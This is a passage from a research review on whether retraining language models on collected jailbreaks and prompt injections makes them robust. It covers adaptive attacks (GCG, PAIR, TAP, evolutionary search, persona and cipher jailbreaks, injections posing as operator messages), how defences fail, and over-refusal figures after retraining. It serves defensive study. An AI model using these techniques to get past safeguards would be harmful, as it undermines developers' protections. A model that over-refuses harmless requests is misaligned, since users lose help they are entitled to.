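Retraining therefore doubled the time needed to find a failure, but a contractor with the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from 37. Both ways of attacking had also supplied training examples, so the result applies to new attacks of familiar kinds. A new kind of attack might have taken less time.

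Stories that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, which suggests that retraining introduced few new weaknesses. On stories that weren't written to fool it, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after retraining. With so few misses, the test could not have detected even a large improvement.

The remaining failures also seemed less serious. One researcher rated ten successful stories per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and the stories that fooled later versions had injuries that were less severe or only implied. This may have more to do with the contractors' tactics than with the classifier, since borderline cases are an easy way to get a low score. Members of the research team used the same tool with different tactics and produced stories with direct injuries that still fooled the classifier.

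### Repeated rounds on chat models

More recent experiments have applied the cycle to models that answer requests. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) ran three rounds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second language model, which saw no existing jailbreaks, to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama would answer them. They then trained Llama to refuse the rewrites that worked, and repeated the process.

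After each round, they tested Llama with five published kinds of attack that were not used in its training. They scored answers from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing harmful answer. The average score before any retraining was 0.479.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm score, five withheld attacks | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
| Raw success rate of the retrained attacker | 51% | 62% | 76% |

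In the first row, withheld attacks did less and less damage, while in the second, the attacker that kept training got past the model more often. The second row overstates the problem, because the quality of the answers the attacker obtained fell. Still, a developer could see either progress or decline in the same experiment, depending on which attacker did the testing.

The gains against withheld attacks also shrank. The first round cut the score by 43%, the second by 40% and the third by 29%. Three rounds are too few to show whether the score would level off well above zero.

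Part of the improvement came from over-refusal. After the first round, Llama still answered all 100 ordinary test prompts, but it complied with only 44% of 250 harmless requests worded to sound dangerous. For those about things like games or stories, the rate was 8%. The attacker had relied heavily on fictional framing, and the model had learned to treat fiction as a sign of an attack. Llama's score on a general test of helpfulness fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

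*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three runs in which the defender was retrained twelve times and the attacker twenty-four times. The median share of attacks that worked against the current defender rose from about 4% in the first three attacker updates to 40% in the last three. This rise alone doesn't show that retraining failed, since the attacker started with no practice and might have improved even faster against a defender that wasn't retrained.

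A companion paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), compares a regularly retrained defender with one that never changed. In the last four attacker updates, between 57% and 65% of attacks worked against the retrained defender, and between 51% and 67% worked against the unchanged one. Retraining made almost no difference by then, although it may have slowed the attacker slightly in the middle of the run. This was a single run, so small differences could be due to chance.

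The defender had fit its training data almost perfectly. On the last 20 training pairs of each late update, it always favored the right response more strongly than the original model did. Meanwhile, the training data had become less varied because they followed whichever attacks were succeeding. Over the first six rounds, the share of attacks presented as hypothetical questions rose from 16% to 56%. Each round also used only 64 attack examples, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in the other experiments, so more data might have given a better result.

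OpenAI's self-play training, in which an attacking model and several defenders learn at the same time, is by far the largest version of the cycle. It used about as much compute as the company's main reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. In smaller controlled experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders became more robust when the attacker learned alongside them than when it stayed fixed. Later attackers were also better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender.

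The company then used its final attacker, GPT-Red, to help train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios kept out of training, fewer than 4% of its attempts worked. That is a strong result, especially since GPT-Red could test and revise attacks on GPT-5.6 before submitting one. But GPT-Red had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The original Go attacker could also consult the new defender's network while choosing its moves, and it still lost every game until Tseng and colleagues retrained it. The comparison is loose, because a language model can change its approach much more freely than a Go program. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 would be the closest equivalent to the test that KataGo failed.

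### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in many ways, and nobody has tested these differences separately. Still, some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

The cycle can fail even on a narrow task. Go has simple rules and a clear winner, and nearly all the successful attacks belonged to one family, yet the defence failed. The sentence task's narrowness helped more, because there were hundreds of examples for each of only ten paragraphs, but the gains did not extend beyond that material. A company's chatbot has to handle requests on any subject, so its developer can't expect such dense coverage.

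Variety in the training attacks probably matters as well. In Go, each attacker was developed from the previous one and inherited its basic strategy, whereas 121 different people wrote the statements for the updated sentence model. Those statements had a somewhat wider vocabulary than the ordinary ones and resembled each other less. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi and colleagues tested this more cleanly by replacing their attacker's rewrites with attacks from PAIR and keeping everything else the same. The average score on the five test attacks then fell by 29% instead of 43%. The model trained on PAIR attacks resisted PAIR well but did much worse against the others. Lack of variety doesn't fully explain the Go defender's losses, though, because the fresh attacker beat it with another ring, a kind of attack it had already trained against.

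The best-supported explanation is that the attackers differed in how much they could learn. Wallace, Williams and colleagues had one group of workers attack the same unchanged model for twenty rounds, and its success rate stayed flat. Attackers who learned from experience should have improved, as the trained attackers did against their frozen opponent in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. Crowd workers had little reason to develop a new method, since an easy trick earned the same bonus as a clever one and each task lasted only ten statements. Their falling success rate is therefore good evidence about casual attackers but weak evidence about someone who would spend months on a single target.

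Whether anyone has used the final attack before matters less than how much the attacker has practiced against the final defender. The crowd workers in round 20 and Redwood's contractors all wrote new attacks and could see how the current model responded. In Go, the attacker succeeded because it practiced for many GPU-days against the final defender. No one has trained an attacker this way against the final sentence model, and such an attacker might well do much better than the workers did.

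The two results are compatible. Retraining made attacks harder to find for people with limited time, and it made the Go defender much safer against some attackers when the defender could search longer. But attackers with enough practice could still win. In both cases the defender was still improving against the attacks it had seen, so its training record didn't show how it would do against a better attacker.

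Tseng and colleagues think a large enough corpus might still protect a Go program completely, because learning to resist any one fixed attack took little compute. Training the nine attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the nine defenders, so they suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks. Their experiment gives no estimate of how many attacks would be enough. A human expert can play several of the attackers' winning strategies without using any compute.

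## Trained defences against withheld attacks and against adaptive attackers

Tests of defences for language models show much the same pattern as the Go experiment. A model or filter trained on known attacks often resists withheld attacks well but does much worse when an attacker can adapt attacks to it, though how much worse varies a great deal.

### Six examples turned into thousands

Peng and colleagues have some of the best evidence that training on a few known attacks can protect against many new ones. They trained an input filter on six known jailbreaks and machine-written variants. It cut the success rate of attacks using the same strategies more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions more than 15-fold.

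A language model wrote each variant by summarizing the strategy in the example, then writing a new prompt that applied it to a different harmful request. This way, the filter could learn to recognize the strategy across different topics. In total, the filter learned from about 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless queries. Some variants were useless, such as one that was supposed to ask for bomb instructions but instead asked how to build a device for warning the neighborhood in an emergency.

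Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules from the same examples. With one example per strategy, the rules cut the success rate of those strategies more than 15-fold. They lost more of their effect on the altered versions than the filter did, apparently because the filter had learned something more general than particular wordings.

The altered versions were still static attacks, which the researchers had fixed in advance. Even PAIR, which normally revises a request after each refusal, could not revise it against the new filter.

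A real attacker would try other alterations and keep any that worked. Suppose an altered attack succeeded half the time before the filter was retrained and one time in 30 afterwards, a 15-fold drop. If the attacker tried 30 different alterations, each with an independent one-in-30 chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would work.

Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design attacks around it. In a small example from their own experiment, many-shot prompts never got past the original filter until the researchers added text addressed to the filter, which is itself a language model and followed the instructions in that text.

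The retrained filter blocked only slightly more harmless queries than before. The increase may be larger in practice, because the harmless queries used for training and testing came from the same public collection. Moderation software had also removed inappropriate content from that collection, so it probably contains few harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Training on plain harmful requests

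Teaching a model to refuse a harmful request more firmly may be enough to make it refuse the same request in disguise. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AttentionSwitch* on five open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Their defence leaves the weights unchanged. It selects 20% of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and learns when to strengthen or weaken the output of each.

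The training set had only 30 examples: 15 harmful requests paired with refusals and 15 harmless ones paired with ordinary answers. In the main version, the harmful examples were five plain requests, five jailbreaks written by people and five GCG attacks. Obidov and colleagues then repeated the training with 15 harmful examples of a single kind.

They tested each version on 2,115 harmful prompts in nine equal groups. One group contained plain harmful requests, one contained jailbreaks written by people, one came from PAIR, and six came from GCG and similar automated searches. The table gives averages over the five models. Over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the models refused.

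| Harmful training examples | Rejected, all nine groups | Rejected, PAIR only | Ordinary requests answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.2% | 48.9% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain requests | 96.4% | 93.8% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Five of each kind | 96.6% | 92.3% | 97.7% | 10.1% |
| 15 GCG attacks | 97.2% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| 15 jailbreaks written by people | 98.3% | 98.5% | 97.0% | 11.1% |

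Training on fifteen plain requests gave a rejection rate of 96.44%. Replacing ten of them with real attacks gave 96.58%. When the team repeated the mixed training with three other random seeds, the average was 96.74%, so the difference between plain and mixed training is within the range of chance.

The original models already rejected 71% of the prompts, and the refusals in the training data were modeled on ones they already gave, so the training may have worked mainly by strengthening an existing tendency to refuse. If a jailbreak leaves the harmful request recognizable, a model that refuses the plain version more firmly will often refuse the disguised one too. A developer with a large harvested corpus might get much of its benefit from the harmful requests alone, without the jailbreaks.

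The last row of the table is a reason not to overstate this conclusion. Training on fifteen jailbreaks written by people cut the share of prompts that got through to 1.7%, from 3.6% with plain requests. It also gave the best protection against PAIR, which was never in the training data, while training on GCG attacks protected against PAIR no better than training on plain requests. Some attack examples seem to be much more useful for training than others. But each version was trained on a single set of 15 examples, and six of the nine test groups are similar automated attacks, so the averages reflect performance against that kind of attack more than against jailbreaks in general.

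The approach also has no obvious equivalent for prompt injection. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that a perfectly safe model could still follow an injected instruction, because the instruction itself can be legitimate. Sending an email, for example, is harmless when the user asks for it. A model can't learn to resist injections by refusing to send emails, so it has to be trained on instructions that come from the wrong source.

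Using 120 examples instead of 30 raised the rejection rate of the mixed version of the defence to 99.05%, stopping almost three quarters of the attacks that had still worked. It also raised over-refusal from 10.1% to 13.0%.

When Obidov and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train the models' weights on the same 30 examples, the models rejected 96.14% of harmful prompts, almost the same as with AttentionSwitch. But they answered only 24.64% of ordinary requests, far fewer than with AttentionSwitch. The rejection rate alone would have made the two defences look equally good. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluated jailbreaks by attack success rate alone.

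### The same defence under adaptive attack

Obidov and colleagues also ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models. They used the version of the defence trained only on plain harmful requests, so the results can be compared with those for the withheld attacks. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| | Original models | Defended models, withheld attacks | Defended models, adaptive attacks |
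|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

Adapting the attacks to the defence made GCG two and a half times as successful and PAIR three times as successful. The defence still cut the success rates of both adapted attacks by more than 60%, so it had done more than block particular prompts.

The averages hide large differences between models. PAIR succeeded 28.5% of the time on the original Llama-3.1. On the defended version, the withheld PAIR attacks succeeded only 1.7% of the time, but the adaptive ones succeeded 21.7% of the time. On Vicuna, the defence cut adaptive PAIR's success rate from 52.8% to 7.7%. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the withheld attacks, because the defended versions of both models rejected more than 98% of the withheld PAIR prompts.

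GCG and PAIR adapted only in a limited sense, because they are general methods run on a new model rather than attacks designed after studying how its defence works.

### Four ways to attack twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues made a much more determined effort. All their attacks repeat the same cycle: propose an attack, score the result, keep the most promising attempts, and use them to propose better ones. They used four versions of it:

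- **Gradient search** changes one token at a time, as GCG does.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write attacks. For each target, the attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts each, and the training then adjusted its weights to favor what had worked.
- **Evolutionary search** keeps a pool of earlier attempts and has Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them in light of the target's responses, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
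- **Human red-teaming** took the form of an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The team chose whichever methods seemed most likely to work against each of the twelve defences and checked the successful attacks by hand.

Three of the defences trained the model itself on attacks. MetaSecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. The evolutionary search succeeded in 96% of the scenarios. Reinforcement learning broke Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, on 100% of the HarmBench requests, and StruQ, another defence against prompt injection, in every case the team tried. StruQ's test was fairly easy for the attacker, who only had to make the model produce a particular phrase.

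Four more defences were filters that classify inputs, similar to the one Peng and colleagues trained. When the filters protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, the evolutionary search got past three of them in more than 90% of scenarios and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. The search had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score, which most outside attackers lack. Peng and colleagues' filter has not had a comparable test.

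Nasr and colleagues think the trained defences failed for the same reason that early adversarial training failed on images. The developers used training attacks that were fixed in advance or too weak, but the defences needed training on attacks optimized against the current model at each step. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. For example, MetaSecAlign was trained on simple injection templates in a setting without tools, while AgentDojo tests agents that use tools, so some of MetaSecAlign's failure may come from that difference.

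Most of the attacks that worked against the trained defences were written to look like messages from the system's operator. The evolutionary search also tried other languages, encodings and file formats, but the team noticed no completely new strategy. Although any given defence may not have been trained on all of these tactics, the defences failed against new versions of known tactics, so a catalogue of every known tactic would not have been enough by itself.

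Training did make attacks somewhat harder to find. MetaSecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.3-70B, so the two can be compared on the same AgentDojo scenarios:

| | Llama-3.3-70B | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a fixed attack | 35% | 5% |
| Success rate of the evolutionary search | 100% | 96% |
| Median queries to the first success | 14 | 37 |

Training removed six sevenths of the risk measured by the fixed attack but almost none of the risk measured by the evolutionary search, although a successful search took more than twice as many queries. The real increase in effort is slightly larger, because the median leaves out the 4% of scenarios in which the search never succeeded. Even so, a program can easily make 37 queries.

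### Fine-tuning Gemini

Shi and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, had much larger resources than the developers of most published defences, and they used stronger attacks in training. They built the training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

1. They wrote a large, varied set of conversations in which Gemini uses tools and has access to private information.
2. Three automated attack methods searched for injections that worked on these conversations. A fourth method used the results to produce many thousands more.
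3. For each successful injection, they generated a safe response by adding a warning to the prompt. They kept only responses in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

Gemini then learned from these examples through supervised fine-tuning, with additional reinforcement learning. The model matched other leading models on a public leaderboard at launch, so the training did not noticeably reduce its general usefulness.

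The team first replayed 1,799 old attack prompts, which contained injections optimized against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools that were not in the fine-tuning data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

They then ran the three attack methods again, this time directly on Gemini 2.5. The attacker had to find a single text that would make Gemini give away a user's passport number, without knowing the number or the rest of the conversation. The table shows the share of new test conversations in which the best text worked. The fine-tuning data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

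| Attack method | Tool | Gemini 2.0, undefended | Gemini 2.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor-critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, the success rate fell by about 47 percentage points, but the drop depended heavily on the attack method. Beam search, which builds strings of random-looking tokens, almost stopped working. TAP and actor-critic, which write natural language, still worked in 40% to 95% of conversations. Similarly, in Fu and colleagues' experiments with suffix training, PAIR's natural-language attacks kept working after most attacks that use odd strings had stopped working.

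Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the adaptive tests. But if they had tested only the calendar tool with TAP, they might have concluded that the fine-tuning barely helped.

The attacker needed only familiar methods, since TAP, actor-critic and beam search had all supplied attacks for the training data. TAP also needed fewer queries against Gemini 2.5, finding its best text for each tool after 2,160, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 against Gemini 2.0. A highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 had cost less than $10.

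The table doesn't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning, since Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues suspect that the greater capability made natural-language attacks harder to stop. They had sometimes found that models became easier to attack with improved instruction-following. The fine-tuning may therefore have helped more than the table shows.

Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger than non-adaptive ones. Before the fine-tuning, the team tried three attack methods on eight other defences for Gemini 2.0. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks prepared on the undefended model worked better than attacks prepared on the defended one. In those cases, the defence had probably made successful attacks harder to find without removing the weakness, as obfuscated gradients do in image classifiers. A developer who runs only adaptive attacks could miss the remaining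 weakness, so it is worth also running the attacks prepared on the undefended model.

One of those eight defences was a simple warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, adaptive TAP's success rate was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, compared with 94.6% against the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 without it. Adding the warning to the fine-tuned model reduced the rate to 6.2%. A drawback of the warning is that users sometimes want the model to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also think it may work less well against attacks that take several steps.

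### What a break says about ordinary attackers

All these adaptive tests can show that an attacker with hundreds of queries, a frontier model to write the attacks and access to the filter's scores can break a defence. They don't show how often ordinary attackers would succeed. Nasr and colleagues accept this limitation and say they aimed to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break.

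In their human competition, participants beat every challenge, but most individual submissions failed. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, only 0.2% to 1.3% of submissions succeeded against the three defences tested with it, so someone who tried once or twice would almost certainly have failed.

The success rate against GPT-5 Mini was just as low without the defences, between 0.2% and 1.4%, so the low rate with them is not evidence that they worked. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with the Spotlighting defence and 28.8% without it. Different people attacked different challenges with varying effort, so small differences mean little. Still, a low success rate among ordinary attackers may depend much more on the model than on the added defence.

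The people in the competition also differed greatly from one another. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. An average over all participants would be a poor estimate of any of these attackers' success rates.

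Nasr and colleagues have good reason to focus on the strongest attacker, because security researchers normally assume that attackers know how a system works and have plenty of computing power. By that standard, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours isn't secure. Xu and colleagues add that a defender has to guard against every way in, because an attacker needs only one.

But a defence can be worth having without meeting that standard. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Whether this is enough depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do, as Peng and colleagues point out in discussing when rapid retraining makes sense. If an attacker needs many exchanges with a jailbroken model to do serious harm, the developer has time to notice and retrain the filter, but retraining comes too late if one answer is enough.

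The same defence can therefore be adequate for blocking swear words in a homework helper but inadequate for blocking instructions that could help someone make a weapon. The average success rate of ordinary attempts is a reasonable measure for swear words, but for weapon instructions the developer needs to know how much effort a capable attacker needs to succeed once.

### Adaptive tests in 2026

Newer defences have had more adaptive tests, and those tests have become stronger. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack prompt-injection defences while seeing only the defended model's outputs. Standard reinforcement learning did poorly against strong defences. Almost every attempt failed, so the attacker had few successes to learn from and stopped exploring before it found a working strategy. After Yin and colleagues changed the training to keep the attacker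 exploring and give rare successes more weight, leading defences proved vulnerable across 13 benchmarks. A developer who used only the standard method could have truthfully reported that the defence had survived an adaptive attack.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a fairer way to compare defences, which is to train a separate attacker against the undefended version of each model and against each defended version. This is close to the test that KataGo failed. Each attacker gets some help from starting examples, which come from a pool of 16 injection patterns written by people.

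Other teams train the defender against an attacker that also learns. *CoER* (2026) develops attacker and defender together, and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* trains a defender against an attacker that can see the agent's full transcript and whether the injection worked. Both come closer to the training that Nasr and colleagues recommend. *CoER* advises releasing its models and attack data only with safeguards, because its attacker can produce harmful injections. This is in tension with Nasr and colleagues' wish for defences to be as easy as possible for outsiders to test.

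The most capable models now resist attacks much better than those of 2025, though none is immune. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. Attacks against it succeeded 13% of the time when the attacker had 150 queries and 34% at the largest budget. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro in every AgentDojo scenario, with a median of 13 queries. The scenarios and attackers differ, so the comparison is rough, and it can't show how much of the improvement came from training on attacks.

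A different attacker could have changed the result completely. When the swarm researchers ran an attack from an existing toolkit on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, it broke two, and giving it more turns didn't seem to help. A version of their own attacker broke six with only 25 queries to the defender. Letting the attacker update a database of strategies during the test also helped, since it could reuse what had worked in earlier scenarios. Real attackers share methods in the same way, which a test that starts afresh with each scenario leaves out.

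*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks. The attacker revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets it had been given. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed all three of its secrets. The only defence that held was ordinary program code, which did not depend on training. It checked each response before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

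Such a check works when a developer can specify exactly what must never appear in the output. No simple program can decide whether an essay contains dangerous advice, or whether the user really wanted an email sent. Some defences have the agent plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so that an injection can't add new ones. Nasr and colleagues didn't test these because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. But an agent that must plan everything in advance can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads, such as following instructions in an email from the user's manager.

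## Attacks that carry over between models, and attacks that replace one another

Fixing one attack helps a developer more when many other attacks exploit the same weakness, as in the worked example with 1,000 attack types. If most jailbreaks rely on a few shared weaknesses, training that removes those weaknesses will stop many jailbreaks at once, probably including some that nobody has tried yet.

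Researchers look for shared weaknesses partly by studying transfer, in which an attack made for one model also works on another. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites one explanation from work on image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that different models tend to learn similar "non-robust features", which are patterns that help a model label ordinary pictures but are easy for an attacker to change. An attack on such a pattern can work on every model that has learned it.

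Attacks that transfer between models don't necessarily share a weakness. Two jailbreaks could both work on 20 models and still exploit separate weaknesses that all 20 have. Researchers have to compare the two jailbreaks inside the same model to find out whether fixing the weakness behind one would also stop the other.

### Twenty models and 33 jailbreaks

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested whether attacks transfer more easily between models that process text in similar ways. The researchers applied 33 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to 20 open-weight models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and had another model judge them. Each model served as the source of attacks for every other, which gave 380 ordered pairs.

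To measure how similar two models are, the researchers used only harmless prompts:

1. Give both models the same 10,000 prompts.
2. For each prompt, record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at a point midway or later in the network.
3. Within each model, find the 100 other prompts whose activations are closest.
4. Compare the two models' lists of neighbors. The more neighbors they have in common, the more similar the models are.

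This works for models of different sizes and vocabularies, because it compares which prompts each model treats as alike and not the numbers themselves.

The similarity of the models and the strength of the jailbreak on the source model both helped to predict transfer. Angell (2026), one of the researchers, said in a talk on the study that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer. The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights. No pair of highly similar models had low transfer.

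Similarity on harmless prompts can't fully explain why attacks carry over between models. A listener at the talk pointed out that a model would have almost the same activations on such prompts before and after refusal training, yet respond very differently to harmful requests. Models from the same family often share training data, which could make them both similar and vulnerable to the same attacks.

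The researchers therefore tried to change the similarity directly through distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher". They used three pairs from different families. Each student trained on its teacher's answers to ordinary requests and, to preserve its safety training, on its own refusals of harmful ones. It never saw the teacher's responses to harmful requests. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the largest pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two.

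Jailbreaks that worked on the student then transferred to the teacher more often in all three pairs. With the fixed set of 33 jailbreaks, the gain was small for the smaller models and larger for the bigger ones. The team also used GCG to optimize attacks on the students. Distillation again made little difference in the smallest pair, but Angell described an increase of almost 50% in transfer on larger models and a greater increase on the largest.

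This is better evidence of causation than the correlation, but distillation changes other things besides similarity. The student may pick up the teacher's style of answering, for instance, and three pairs are too few to separate these effects.

Resistance can also pass from one model to another. Before distillation, a jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral character scored almost 0.9 out of 1 against Qwen2.5-7B. After distillation from Llama-3.1-8B, which mostly resisted this jailbreak, Qwen became much more resistant. Angell warned against drawing broad conclusions, since this happened with only one of the jailbreaks. The transfer also depended on the refusals in the training data, because a student model trained without them lost its safeguards.

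### What different jailbreaks have in common

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared different types of jailbreak inside the same model. They used four open chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights and, for each, the 12 to 14 types that worked best on it. For every type *j*, they calculated a vector (a list of numbers that represents a direction):

*v*ⱼ = the average over requests of [ activations with jailbreak *j* − activations without it ]

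They took the activations from the middle layer at the end of the request and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. All pairs had a positive similarity, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

To interpret these numbers, suppose for simplicity that each vector is the sum of a common part of length *c* and an individual part of length *u*, all at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity of two vectors is then *c*²/(*c*² + *u*²), which is 0.5 when the two parts are equally long. Subtracting one jailbreak's vector from another's removes the common part but leaves the individual parts. If this stops the second jailbreak, it probably worked because of the common part.

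Ball and colleagues ran this test on 20 successful examples of each type, subtracting a single vector from the model's activations as it processed them. The table shows the share of jailbreaks that still worked, averaged over all types. The random vector had the same length as the others.

| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that forbid refusing | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
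| An evil persona | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 10.7% |
| A request for an encyclopedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Meaningless GCG suffixes | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Random vector | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

Even a random vector stopped 29% to 43% of the jailbreaks, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any way. But the jailbreak vectors stopped far more, and the one from meaningless suffixes stopped every jailbreak in the test, including those in ordinary language. Adding the jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests, instead of subtracting them, led the models to give harmful answers 27% to 93% of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

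Jailbreaks may share a mechanism in which they make the model represent a request as less harmful. Ball and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and most successful jailbreaks reduced the model's activity along it. But the size of the reduction didn't match how often the jailbreaks worked. On Qwen, the evil persona jailbreak had a relatively small effect on this measure but worked 97% of the time, so jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

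These results suggest that a single fix could stop many jailbreaks, but they don't show that retraining would produce it. Ball and colleagues edited the activations by hand while the model was running. Training on one type of jailbreak might teach the model a much narrower defense. For example, the training Howe and colleagues gave their classifiers taught them to resist suffixes, but not the same kind of text at the start of an input.

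*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) found less in common between attacks. It trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. Each probe was trained on nine types of attack and tested on a tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and probes often did worse than random guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning.

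Both findings can be right, because a probe can do well in training by relying on features specific to the nine types it has seen, even if a common component exists. A developer who trains a model on collected attacks faces the same risk, so in this respect the probes resemble retraining more closely than the hand-made edits do.

### Strings that fail on other models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that GCG strings made on open models also worked on others, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this claim on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). They optimized each 20-token string on 25 harmful requests, usually for up to 24 hours, and then tried it on the other models with the same requests. They measured how much the string increased the share of requests that received a harmful answer, because some models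 answer many harmful requests even without it.

Strings made on Vicuna models worked on some other models, but not consistently. Six of the 13 models had been through preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. On all six, the average increase in attack success was close to zero. Even within the Llama 2 family, strings made for the 7-billion-weight version did not work on the 13-billion version, or the other way round. Two other automated attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, also transferred inconsistently.

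Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment and got similar results on the models included in both studies. They conclude that the disagreement arose mainly because they tested a wider range of models.

Strings optimized for Llama 2 13B increased that model's share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, so they had little success to transfer. This fits the finding that an attack's strength on the source model helps to predict transfer. But strings from the much more vulnerable Vicuna models also failed on the six better-trained models, so the target's safety training clearly matters too.

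*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) found that GCG attacks made on Llama 2 7B never worked on Llama 2 13B or GPT-4, but worked 8% of the time on Vicuna 7B and 30% of the time on GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that models represent harmfulness differently because of differences in their design and training.

A string that works on only one model can still work with many different requests to that model. Meade and colleagues found that, on models whose safety training consisted only of fine-tuning on example answers, most successful strings also worked on harmful requests from five other test sets. Patching such a string could therefore block many attacks on that model, even if the patch doesn't protect any others.

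### Why the type of attack matters

Much of the disagreement about transfer comes from studying different attacks. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* found that persona jailbreaks transfer far more often than ones that disguise a request with a cipher. Persona jailbreaks rely on the meaning of ordinary language, which all capable chat models have learned in similar ways, while a cipher may depend on quirks of a particular model.

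Ciphers can also fail because the target model can't read them. In an example from Angell, a model misunderstood a harmful request with its vowels removed and gave a useless answer. A more capable model might understand the request and comply, so the failure doesn't show that the first model was safer. Ball and colleagues left out two common encodings and all attacks spread over several messages, so their evidence for a common mechanism doesn't cover the types of attack most likely to be exceptions.

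*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal activations. It proves for a simple case that two networks can give the same output for every input while representing the inputs differently. An altered input that causes an error in one such network causes the same error in the other, but a change to one network's activations may not work on the other. In experiments, attacks on the activations of language models succeeded on the models they targeted and failed on others. Among models that process both images and text, such attacks could transfer when the internal representations were similar enough.

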